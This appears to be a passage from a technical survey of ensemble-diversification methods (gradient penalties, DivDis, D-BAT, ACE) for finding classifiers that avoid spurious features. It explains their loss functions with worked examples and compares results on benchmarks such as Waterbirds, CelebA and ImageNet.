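Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photo of an object. In training, any one of the four was enough to predict the label. Each of four test sets kept one picture predictive and randomized the other three. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection, where guessing scores 50%.

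| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Models trained with only that picture predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary models used the digit in each of five repetitions. With the penalty, 32 models were enough to find all four rules, although they learned the hardest one only weakly.

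Gains on realistic photos were much smaller. In one dataset, the training photos showed people doing six activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test photos showed the same activities elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. The best of 64 models improved from 64.9% to 67.1%, but two existing training penalties that don't compare models reached 67.0%. Another benchmark contained paintings, cartoons, photos and sketches. Models were trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth, and the best model improved from 82.9% to 84.2% on average. In both cases the experimenters picked the best model using the test results, so these figures show what a perfect choice among the models would achieve.

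Teney and colleagues stated explicitly that someone still has to choose among the models. They proposed training the diverse models first and using outside information only to select one. That information could be, for example, a few labelled examples from a new setting or an expert's inspection of the gradients. They also could not guarantee that any of the models would learn a good rule. With too few models, each might mix good and spurious features, and with too many, each might learn only a fragment of the intended rule.

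Low gradient similarity doesn't guarantee different features either. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, observe that two networks can have orthogonal gradients while encoding identical information. For example, two models could both classify by the grass but depend on different pixels of it. When Pagliardini and colleagues tried the method with two models on pairs of digits, it hardly helped unless they accepted lower accuracy on the original task. Lee and colleagues found that 16 models trained this way recovered several of the collage rules at the original size of 16 by 16 pixels but only the digit rule at 32 by 32. Larger images presumably offer more ways to satisfy the penalty without learning anything new. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, reduced the number of models needed by constraining the models to align with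 the data manifold, roughly the directions in which real inputs vary.

### DivDis

Lee, Yao and Finn compared the models' answers instead of their gradients. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues call this output-space diversification in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023). It requires unlabelled inputs on which the models' answers can differ, and the results depend heavily on which inputs are used.

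The method, DivDis, uses one network with a shared body and N heads. Each head is a separate output layer that can hold its own hypothesis. All the heads train at once on the loss

Σᵢ C(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

The first term, C, is the usual classification loss of each head on the labelled data. It keeps every head in the near-optimal set.

The second term is the mutual information between the answers of each pair of heads on the unlabelled data. Mutual information measures how much one answer reveals about the other. If p(a, b) is the share of inputs on which the first head answers a and the second answers b, then

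I = Σ p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. When the heads are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total.

The third term prevents heads from minimizing mutual information by giving every unlabelled photo the same answer. A head that always answers "cow" has zero mutual information with every other head. The term compares each head's mix of answers, p(ŷᵢ), with an expected mix, p(y), which is often the mix of labels in the training data. If the developer expects half the photos to show cows and a head answers "cow" for 99% of them, the term is about 0.64. It falls to zero when the head answers "cow" for half of them.

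Lee and colleagues aimed for independence because they did not think disagreement alone was enough. If one head classifies by background and a second head reverses all its answers on the unlabelled photos, the two disagree on every photo, yet both depend entirely on the background. Their mutual information is as high as if they always agreed, so the DivDis loss penalizes this pair.

The first demonstration used points on a plane. Training points from one class filled the upper left quarter, and those from the other filled the lower right. A vertical line through the centre separates the classes, as does a horizontal line or any line at an angle between these two. The unlabelled points covered all four quarters. Two heads began with nearly the same boundary, then diverged after about 100 training steps until one boundary was almost vertical and the other almost horizontal. When the experimenters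 trained 20 heads, each restricted to a straight line, the heads spread across the whole range of lines that fit the labels.

This is the closest the method came to mapping an entire near-optimal set. The set was unusually easy to cover because essentially only the angle of the line could vary. Image networks can differ in far more ways, and most of the DivDis experiments on images used only two heads.

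### D-BAT

Pagliardini and colleagues published a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains separate models one after another:

1. Train the first model in the ordinary way.
2. Train a second model on the same labelled data, with an added penalty when it agrees with the first model on unlabelled inputs.
3. To get more models, train each new one against all the earlier ones.

For a task with two classes, 0 and 1, the penalty on an unlabelled input is

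A = −ln [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the chance that the two models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random using its own probabilities. The second model minimizes its classification loss plus α times this penalty, where α is a weight that the developer chooses. With more than two classes, the method groups them into the class that one of the models predicts and everything else.

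If both models give "cow" a probability of 90%, the bracket is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives "camel" 90% instead, the bracket is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the penalty falls to 0.20. If the second model gives each class 50%, the penalty is 0.69 whatever the first model predicts.

D-BAT is based on a worst-case argument. If the true rule fits both the training data and the new data, the first model's error on the new data is its disagreement with the true rule. This can't exceed its disagreement with whichever rule that fits the training data contradicts it most on the new data. In the cow example, no rule that fits the training data disagrees with the background rule on more than the 20% of photos with swapped backgrounds, so the background rule's error is at most 20%. D-BAT trains the second model to try to find the most contradictory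 rule, and the two models' disagreement gives an estimate of the first model's maximum error.

Pagliardini and colleagues also proved a small result for the case where colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in the training data. If the first model uses only colour, and the unlabelled inputs contain only the combinations of colour and shape missing from training, then the second model that minimizes the D-BAT loss uses only shape. The proof would not work without new combinations in the unlabelled data.

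Training both models at the same time proved unstable. It also tended to produce more complex rules than training them in sequence did, and it could miss the simplest rule. In sequential training, the first model learns the simplest rule, which is useful because that rule is sometimes the right one.

### Independence or contradiction

DivDis and D-BAT reward different amounts of disagreement. The table shows this for two models that each answer "cow" on half of the unlabelled photos. The mutual information figure treats every answer as a definite choice, and the D-BAT figure assumes that both models assign 90% probability to the class they choose.

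| Disagreement rate | Mutual information | Average D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 1.71 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.20 |

Mutual information is lowest when the models disagree on half the photos, and it rises again to ln 2, or 0.69, when they disagree on all of them. The D-BAT penalty keeps falling until the models disagree on every photo.

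For this reason, Pagliardini and colleagues considered mutual information the wrong measure. They used the points on a plane again, but drew the unlabelled points only from the two quarters that the training data left empty, where the horizontal and vertical rules always give opposite answers. With the horizontal rule as the first model, maximizing disagreement produced the vertical rule, while minimizing mutual information produced a diagonal line.

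Lee and colleagues had drawn their unlabelled points from all four quarters. On those points, the same two rules disagree half the time and are exactly independent, so the mutual-information loss finds them. Each loss suits one of these collections of unlabelled points, and a developer who doesn't know the intended rule can't check in advance which kind they have.

D-BAT can calculate its penalty one input at a time, but DivDis needs a reasonably large batch because mutual information depends on how often each pair of answers occurs. D-BAT also trains a new network for every hypothesis, while DivDis trains one network regardless of the number of heads. Each DivDis training step takes about twice as long as normal because the network processes both a labelled batch and an unlabelled one.

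Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, later examined losses of the D-BAT kind. Ideally, these methods would maximize the disagreement rate on new inputs minus the error or disagreement on the original data. Gradient descent can't work with counts of disagreements because they don't change smoothly, so each method substitutes a smooth loss. Marchant and colleagues proved that two published substitutes can reach their optimum without maximizing this difference, and noted that D-BAT's substitute has no guarantee of maximizing it either. They designed a replacement that has this guarantee, at least with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model. In their tests, it produced more disagreement than the earlier losses in almost 80% of cases. The disagreement rate after training can therefore be low because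 of the choice of loss, even when a conflicting rule exists.

### Choosing a head with a few labels

To choose between the disagreeing heads, DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are, adding up |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| over all pairs of heads. If one head gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05, the distance between them is 0.9. A person labels the m inputs with the largest totals, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most right. Most of the experiments used m = 16 with two heads. On the images of digits and photos, a single label was enough.

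The developer can instead label inputs at random, which allows the labelling to happen before training. As with the cow photos, this takes more labels. Lee and colleagues showed that

m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two heads, a gap of 20 percentage points and a 5% chance of a mistake, this comes to about 220 labels. With 20 heads it is about 330, so extra heads add little to the cost. A gap of 50 points between two heads reduces the number to about 35. These are safe upper limits, and in the digit and photo experiment, 32 random labels were enough.

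A third option needs no new labels. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, to a training image of a digit and a vehicle. Both heads gave the same answer, but the highlighted region was the digit for one and the vehicle for the other. A person who knew that the vehicle was the relevant feature could choose the right head from this one image. The difference is easy to see here because the two features are in separate parts of the picture. Grad-CAM would help less if both rules used the same part, for example if one used the colour of a bird's wing and the other used its shape.

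All three options can only select among the rules that the heads learned in training. If no head learned the intended rule, more labels can show that every head is wrong but can't produce the intended rule.

### Results under complete correlation

The main test of DivDis used Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out water birds and land birds pasted onto photos of water or land. Lee and colleagues removed every training image in which the bird and the background didn't match, but the unlabelled images still included all four combinations of bird and background. Lee and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination the model handles worst.

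They altered two other datasets in the same way. CelebA contains celebrity photos labelled with attributes such as "wavy hair". In MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs used in the BERT studies, words such as "never" often appear in contradictions. The table compares DivDis with standard training and with Group DRO, which gives extra weight to groups of training examples with high loss.

| Intended feature and spurious feature | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
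|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth and lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| "Attractive" and smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair and high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup and big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Relation between sentences and negation | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

Guessing would score 50% on each task except the last, where it would score 33%. Standard training scored far below chance on the birds because the background rule is wrong on every mismatched image. Group DRO can't do much here because the training data contains no mismatched examples to weight more heavily. DivDis did much better on most of the tasks, but on wavy hair it did worse than both other methods. Standard training already scored 71.9% on that task, so the easy rule may have been closer to the intended one.

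The gain on the birds came from diversification. An ensemble of two ordinary networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, and using labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. Two models trained with the gradient penalty scored 33.4%, although Teney and colleagues had needed many more models for their own results.

The experimenters also varied the number of labels from 4 to 128 on the bird task and on a CelebA task. They compared DivDis with two other methods. One added the labelled examples to the training data, and the other trained a network normally and then refitted its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. DivDis with 4 labels outperformed both methods with 128. This comparison counts only labels, but DivDis also trained on the unlabelled images, where birds appeared on both backgrounds, and the other two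 methods did not use them. A developer who already has such a collection needs fewer labels with DivDis, but one who doesn't would have to gather it first, which requires some idea of which situations are missing from the training data.

D-BAT's main results have a similar pattern. Pagliardini and colleagues trained two models per task and picked the better one using labelled validation data. In the first three tasks of the next table, the two features always matched in the training data but not in the validation data. The last two columns differ in whether the unlabelled inputs came from the test distribution or a different one.

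| Task | Standard training | D-BAT, unlabelled inputs like the test | D-BAT, other unlabelled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape, with matching colour | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Clothing, with matching digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Car or truck, with matching digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds, 95% matching backgrounds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |
| Household objects in a new visual style | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
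| Tumour tissue from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

For the "other" inputs in the car and truck task, the experimenters replaced the vehicles with frogs, cats and other things that appeared in neither the training data nor the test. D-BAT's improvement over standard training then fell from 23 points to 8. A similar change hardly affected the results on the coloured digits, though that version used only the digits 0 to 4 in training, and standard training scored 27.1% on it. On the household objects, D-BAT made almost no difference with either kind of "other" input.

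### Results on less extreme data

In most real datasets, some training examples break the correlation. The original Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, 240 of which show the bird on the "wrong" background. Specialized methods can use these few images, but they usually have settings that developers tune best with validation data labeled by group. JTT, which trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first got wrong, reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% with these labels and 62.5% without them. DivDis reached 85.6% with them and 81.0% without.

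On the standard CelebA task, DivDis scored 55.0% with or without group records, while JTT scored 81.1% with them and 40.6% without. DivDis therefore outperformed JTT only when nobody had identified and labelled the spurious feature.

Lee and colleagues also found that the DivDis settings with higher accuracy on held-out training data tended to have better worst-group accuracy. In these experiments, held-out accuracy was a reasonable guide to how strongly to train the heads to disagree, though it can't identify the right head.

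A more natural test uses the Camelyon17 dataset of lymph node tissue images from several hospitals, where the task is to recognise tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no training labels. DivDis used about 456,000 labelled images and 600,000 unlabelled ones and reached 90.4% accuracy. The best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images reached 86.7%.

The evidence from chest X-rays is weaker. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in the chest when they are X-rayed, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the condition. The relevant patients are those without a drain, whom doctors have yet to treat. For them, DivDis raised the chance that a sick patient scores higher than a healthy one from 71.7% to 73.7%. The researchers had also chosen the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which they could do only because earlier work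 had identified drains as the problem.

Disagreement between models can be useful even if no one chooses between them. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five kinds of object and then tested them on unfamiliar kinds. Ordinary ensembles often gave one of the five familiar classes a probability above 90%. With D-BAT, most of the top probabilities were below 70%, because averaging the members' conflicting answers lowered them. D-BAT's accuracy on the familiar objects was 91.2%, compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) applies the same approach to remote-sensing images. It trains several heads to label clear images correctly and to disagree on blurred copies, which replace a separate unlabelled collection. Each image has a 30% chance of being blurred.

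D-BAT depends on the weight α, and the best values in the experiments ranged from 1 down to one millionth. Pagliardini and colleagues give two reasons for this range. If the unlabelled inputs resemble the training data and the first model is already right about most of them, a large α forces the second model to make errors. Large networks can also find ways to disagree on the unlabelled inputs without learning a new feature for the original task. For example, if all the unlabelled animal photos have a date stamped in one corner, the second model can classify by background when there is no date and give the opposite answer when there is one. It then fits every training label and contradicts the first model on every unlabelled photo without learning anything about the shape of a cow.

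## When disagreement finds the wrong rules, from 2023

DivDis and D-BAT train models to give different answers on unlabelled inputs, so that at least one of them might learn the intended rule. Benoit and colleagues tested both methods with different unlabelled inputs and different types of network, and found many cases in which no model had learned the intended rule. For their main results, they assumed that someone would always pick the best of the trained models, so a low score there means that none of them was good.

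### A boundary that turns with the unlabelled data

They began with a set of points on a plane that earlier researchers had used. The training points fill two opposite quarters, so both a vertical and a horizontal boundary fit them. Suppose the vertical boundary is the intended rule and the first model has learned the horizontal one. The second model's boundary can be any straight line through the centre.

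The two rules disagree on all the unlabelled points if those points come only from the two quarters missing in training, and on half of them if they cover all four quarters evenly. Benoit and colleagues proved which boundary the second model learns with each loss. They trained the DivDis models one after another, as D-BAT does, so that only the losses differed.

| Disagreement rate between the two rules | Second model with D-BAT | Second model with the DivDis loss |
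|---|---|---|
| 100% | Vertical | 45° from vertical |
| 75% | Horizontal, with all answers reversed | 34° from vertical |
| 50% | Horizontal, with all answers reversed | Vertical |

The DivDis loss is lowest when the second model contradicts the first on exactly half of the unlabelled points. If m is the disagreement rate between the two rules, the boundary that achieves this leans away from the vertical by

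angle = arctan(2 − 1/m)

The angle is zero only when m is 50%. When m is 100%, the boundary fits every training point, but it runs diagonally through the two missing quarters and mislabels a quarter of the whole square.

D-BAT fails differently because its penalty is lowest when the second model contradicts the first everywhere. The only straight line that does this on all four quarters is the horizontal one with its answers reversed, which gets every training example wrong. The proof assumes that both models are completely confident, so if they agree on even one unlabelled point, the penalty is infinite and outweighs any training error. In experiments with ordinary probabilities, the boundary turned gradually from the vertical towards the reversed rule as the disagreement rate fell. Small neural networks, which can have curved boundaries, also misclassified training points with D-BAT at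 rates of 75% and 50%.

The problem here seems to come more from the smooth loss than from the goal of disagreeing. Marchant and colleagues write the ideal goal as α times the disagreement rate on new inputs, minus the error rate on the labelled ones. On the evenly spread points, the vertical rule scores α/2, because it contradicts the horizontal rule on half of them and makes no training errors. The reversed rule scores α − 1. The vertical rule scores higher for any α below 2, so a method that could count disagreements directly would find it.

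### Photographs with a controlled disagreement rate

Benoit and colleagues repeated the test with images of a digit above a car or truck. The digit and the vehicle always matched in the training images, and the experimenters controlled how often they matched in the unlabelled ones. D-BAT again did best when they never matched, and DivDis when they matched half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points under other conditions. It fell to chance as the unlabelled images became more like the training images, because the two rules no longer disagreed.

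Neither adjusting α for each set of unlabelled images nor training more models made up for the loss. Even with the best α for each case, D-BAT and DivDis each still worked best with the same kind of unlabelled images as before.

The effect was much smaller on the CelebA celebrity photos, where the intended feature was hair colour and the spurious one was gender.

| Disagreement rate on unlabelled photos | D-BAT | DivDis loss, models trained in sequence |
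|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method lost less than two points in the condition that favoured the other. Having some conflict in the unlabelled photos mattered far more than having the ideal amount. These are average accuracies, though, so the drop could be larger for a small group such as blond men.

As a remedy, Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the disagreement rate and mixing the two losses accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable disagreement rate. A developer would need some idea of the competing rules to do either.

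### The choice of network

The type of network and its pretraining mattered about as much as the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues tried ten combinations of network and pretraining on two tasks, the version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always match in training and the recognition of household objects in a new visual style. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the birds and average accuracy for the objects. The D-BAT figures are for its second model, and the DivDis figures for the better of two heads. A vision transformer is an image network with the same basic design as current language models.

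| Network and pretraining | Birds, D-BAT | Birds, DivDis | Objects, D-BAT | Objects, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 15.0% | 25.0% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained without labels (MoCo-v2) | 36.1% | 49.4% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels (MAE) | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
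| Vision transformer, pretrained with labels | 57.2% | 22.7% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

The second-best combination scored between 10 and 21 points lower than the best. The vision transformer pretrained with labels was the best choice for household objects, but with it DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 22.7% on the birds, well below guessing. General accuracy did not predict the best network either. The MAE transformer was the most accurate of the networks on ordinary ImageNet photos, but it was not the best for either method on either task.

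The 70.5% for DivDis on the birds is lower than the 82.4% that its inventors reported with the same type of network. The difference may be because Benoit and colleagues used a different build of the dataset and, for a fair comparison with D-BAT, switched off the random image alterations that DivDis normally applies during training.

The failed models had learned rules that the networks learn readily but that had little to do with the intended one. Benoit and colleagues checked this with an agreement score, which measures how well a rule suits a type of network. They labelled images according to the rule, trained two networks on them from different starting weights, and counted how often the two agreed on new images. On CIFAR-10 photos, the intended rule scored 0.83 and a rule that labelled the new images at random scored 0.63. The rules that D-BAT and DivDis found by diversification scored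 0.82 and 0.81, but they labelled only about 60% and 57% of test photos correctly.

Pretraining seems to change which rules models learn easily. In this experiment on the bird photos, the agreement scores were similar with and without pretraining, but pretraining raised worst-group accuracy from 25% to 59% for D-BAT and from 29% to 81% for DivDis.

The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. To show this, Benoit and colleagues used one labelling of CIFAR-10 that a multilayer perceptron learns easily and another that suits a small ResNet. They trained D-BAT on about 12,000 images on which both matched the intended labelling. They also prepared two sets of unlabelled images. In each set, one labelling always contradicted the intended one, while the other matched it half the time.

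| Labelling that always contradicts the intended rule | Perceptron | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| The one that suits the perceptron | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one that suits the ResNet | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The labelled images were the same in all four cases. D-BAT worked when the unlabelled images contradicted whatever rule the first model had learned, and that rule depended on the network. Benoit and colleagues designed the image sets to produce this reversal, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it would happen by accident. They tested only D-BAT, because DivDis trains its heads together, which makes such a targeted test hard to construct.

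### Many different rules, none of them right

When two models both miss the intended rule, training more models may not help. Benoit and colleagues tried up to five with the second-best networks and saw no meaningful gain. On the birds, the accuracy of D-BAT's best model stayed at 57.1% because each later model was worse than the second. DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. Its accuracy fell with many more heads, possibly because the loss averages over all pairs of heads and becomes hard to optimize with more than about eight.

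By contrast, increasing the number of models from 8 to 32 had helped Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty recover the harder rules on collages of four pictures. The benefit of extra models may therefore depend on the method and on how cleanly the features separate.

Training more models is also unlikely to help much by itself, because a flexible network can fit the training data while labelling n new inputs in any of 2^n ways. Requiring the models to differ rules out very few of these labellings. Benoit and colleagues proved that as many as 2n − 1 rules can each disagree with every other on at least half of the new inputs without any of them doing better than chance.

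For example, suppose four photos all show cows. Any two of the seven rules below disagree on at least two of the photos, and no rule gets more than two right.

| Rule | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cow | camel | cow | camel | 2 |
| B | cow | cow | camel | camel | 2 |
| C | cow | camel | camel | cow | 2 |
| D | camel | camel | camel | camel | 0 |
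| E | camel | cow | camel | cow | 2 |
| F | camel | camel | cow | cow | 2 |
| G | camel | cow | cow | camel | 2 |

The same construction gives 2,047 rules for 1,024 photos. Real training doesn't choose among such rules arbitrarily, because a network's inductive bias makes some much more likely than others. The proof shows that any method that succeeds does so partly because of that bias, and that the disagreement loss cannot replace it.

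If the trained models had learned only these seven rules, labelling all four photos would rule out all seven. The developer would then have to train again with a different network or different unlabelled data, or add the new labels to the training set. Benoit and colleagues recommend using different architectures and pretraining for the different hypotheses, so that one unsuitable network doesn't limit them all.

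### Diversification on ImageNet

Most of these experiments had two classes and a known spurious feature. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) tried the methods on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photos and 1,000 classes. They trained five models at a time from the same pretrained vision transformer, updating only the last two layers. For DivDis and D-BAT, they used drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects as the unlabelled inputs.

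The next table shows the accuracy of the best model in each group of five, chosen with the test labels.

| Models | Photos selected to be difficult | Drawings and other renditions | Lightly corrupted photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 37.9% | 44.7% | 75.6% |
| Five ordinary models with varied training settings | 38.5% | 45.4% | 77.4% |
| Five with D-BAT | 36.6% | 44.3% | 77.3% |
| Five with DivDis | 35.8% | 40.8% | 77.2% |

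Varying the training settings worked better than either diversification method. On the difficult photos and the renditions, even the best diversified model was less accurate than a single ordinary one. The diversified models also did not differ much from each other. On lightly corrupted photos, the five D-BAT models gave an average of 1.04 different answers per photo, compared with 1.09 for five ordinary models.

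The comparison may have put D-BAT at a disadvantage. Rubinstein and colleagues trained its models simultaneously, which its inventors had found unstable. They also kept most of the network fixed, which may have limited the features available to all the models. But training separate full networks in sequence would have taken much more compute.

Their own method, Scalable Ensemble Diversification, needs no separate unlabelled collection. It encourages models to disagree on training photos that the ensemble finds difficult. The weight of the disagreement penalty on a photo is

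weight = loss on the photo / (average loss in the batch)²

A photo with a loss of 2 in a batch that averages 0.5 gets a weight of 8. Early in training, when the average might be 4, a photo with a loss of 6 gets a weight below 0.4, so the penalty has little effect until the models are reasonably accurate. Using only one random pair of models per batch cut the time for one pass through the data from 585 seconds to 53.

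When Rubinstein and colleagues averaged the five models' outputs, their method scored about 48% on the renditions, compared with 45.2% for D-BAT and 46.5% for ordinary models with varied settings. Much of that gain may come from the random pairing, because accuracy fell to 44.9% when they applied the penalty to all five models in every batch. They also noticed that random pairing sometimes made the models more diverse even without a disagreement penalty.

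The labels on the difficult photos create another problem. If two models disagree on a labelled photo, at least one is wrong, so a strong penalty pushes models out of the near-optimal set. In the most diverse ensemble, all five models gave different answers on almost every photo, and the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos was 1.0%. That ensemble was the best at detecting corrupted photos from its members' disagreement, but it was useless for finding competing rules that fit the training data.

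A milder setting kept 82.9% accuracy. Its models usually agreed on ordinary photos but gave nearly five different answers on photos of plants outside the 1,000 classes. Disagreement at this scale can therefore flag unfamiliar inputs, which is easier than finding the intended rule.

On the original Waterbirds data, where some training photos break the correlation, DivDis still had the best single model, with a worst-group accuracy of 87.2%. D-BAT reached 78.3% and the new method about 83%. The ImageNet results may be poor partly because ImageNet has no single dominant spurious feature for the models to separate from the intended one.

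### ACE: disagreement on a few inputs

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address the sensitivity to the disagreement rate, though they do not cite the earlier critique. They replace the fixed targets of 50% and 100% with a minimum rate that the developer sets. ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, and concept extrapolation means applying a learned concept correctly in new situations.

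The method uses two heads on a shared network. Suppose that a developer has 1,000 unlabelled photos and assumes that the competing rules disagree on at least 10% of them, which is 100 photos. There are two ways to disagree, so ACE selects 50 photos for each:

1. For each photo, multiply the first head's probability of "cow" by the second head's probability of "camel". Select the 50 photos with the highest products.
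2. Do the same with the answers swapped, and select another 50.
3. Train the heads to give these conflicting answers more confidently on the selected photos, while both continue to fit the labelled data.
4. Repeat the selection with the updated heads.

If T₁ and T₂ are the two sets of k selected photos, the loss on the unlabelled data is

(1/k) Σ_{x in T₁} [ −ln p₁(cow | x) − ln p₂(camel | x) ] + (1/k) Σ_{x in T₂} [ −ln p₁(camel | x) − ln p₂(cow | x) ]

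This is a top-k loss because it counts only the k strongest candidates for each kind of conflict. Suppose the first head gives "cow" a probability of 0.7 on some photo and the second gives "camel" 0.6. The product is 0.42, and if that is high enough for selection, the photo adds 0.87 to the sum. Raising both probabilities to 0.95 reduces its contribution to 0.10. The 900 or so photos outside the two sets add nothing, so the heads can still agree on them.

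The heads start out slightly different because their starting weights are random, and training enlarges those differences. In practice, ACE makes its selection within small batches and raises the minimum gradually from zero, which helped considerably when the developer's assumed rate was too high.

Daniels and colleagues justify the loss with proper scoring, an idea from statistics. A loss is proper if no answer achieves a lower loss than the true one. Here the true answer is a pair of heads that each follow one of the competing rules exactly.

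Suppose the 1,000 photos include 100 cows on sand and 100 camels on grass. If one head follows the animal and the other follows the background, they disagree confidently on these 200 photos. ACE selects 50 of each kind, and the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. The loss would also be zero at any assumed rate up to 20%. At an assumed rate of 50%, ACE would select 250 photos for each kind, but only 100 of each exist, so the loss would push the heads to disagree on 300 photos where both rules give the same answer.

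The D-BAT penalty is proper only if the rules disagree on every unlabelled input, and the DivDis loss only if the rules are independent. Independent rules disagree on 50% of the inputs if each rule divides them evenly between the classes, but on only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% if, for example, each rule labels 90% of the photos "cow".

Wrong answers can still score as well as correct ones under a proper loss. Ordinary training is proper because two correct heads have the lowest possible loss, but two heads that both follow the background have the same loss. ACE excludes identical heads but not every other wrong pair. If 50 cow photos and 50 camel photos happen to have a date stamp, two heads could give opposite answers on these photos and agree on all the others, and the loss would again be zero.

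Daniels and colleagues expect the gaps between natural clusters of data to help ACE's heads learn human concepts. ACE trains each head to give definite answers, which tends to move its boundary away from regions with many inputs. If human concepts also have their boundaries where inputs are scarce, the heads should learn those concepts more often than mixtures of them. The researchers' version of the plane test suits this assumption because its points form four tight clusters, while the original spread its points evenly over the square.

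### How well ACE works

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis and D-BAT on six tasks in which the two features always matched in training. The tasks used the clusters on a plane, two sets of composite images with digits, the bird and celebrity photos, and pairs of sentences. The researchers set the disagreement rate on the unlabelled data to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and measured how well the two heads recovered the intended and spurious rules.

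ACE with an assumed minimum of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%, and its advantage shrank as the true rate rose. With an assumed minimum of 50%, it outperformed the other methods at true rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as in the tests by Benoit and colleagues. ACE is therefore accurate over a wider range of true rates than the earlier methods, but no single setting was best at every rate.

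The experimenters also used the original Waterbirds data, where bird type and background are only partly correlated. The table gives average accuracy for the bird, accuracy for the background, and worst-group accuracy for the bird. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Method | Bird | Background | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% ± 2.9 | 63.1% ± 2.9 | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
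| D-BAT | 60.2% ± 19.4 | 68.7% ± 1.5 | 33.1% ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0% ± 3.2 | 72.9% ± 1.3 | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE, assumed minimum 10% | 88.9% ± 1.3 | 74.0% ± 3.6 | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| ACE, assumed minimum 50% | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 90.7% ± 1.1 | 70.9% ± 2.3 |

ACE's lead over DivDis in the worst group is well within the variation between runs, but its lead on the background is much clearer. With DivDis, one head learned the bird fairly well, but neither learned the background cleanly. With ACE at the higher setting, one head came close to classifying by the bird and the other by the background. This helps little if a developer only wants a good bird classifier, but it is valuable to someone who wants to know which other rules fit the training data.

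The higher setting had an advantage here because bird and background conflict in about half of this dataset's unlabelled photos. At 10%, ACE did little better than standard training in the worst group.

Daniels and colleagues list this sensitivity to the assumed rate as one of ACE's two main limitations. They propose finding the rate by running ACE with several minimum rates and checking the loss on fresh data, which should rise once the assumed rate exceeds the true one. The signal was very strong on the artificial images but only moderate on the bird and celebrity photos. They also used the true rates to choose the cut-off for a "substantial" rise, so it would need testing on new datasets.

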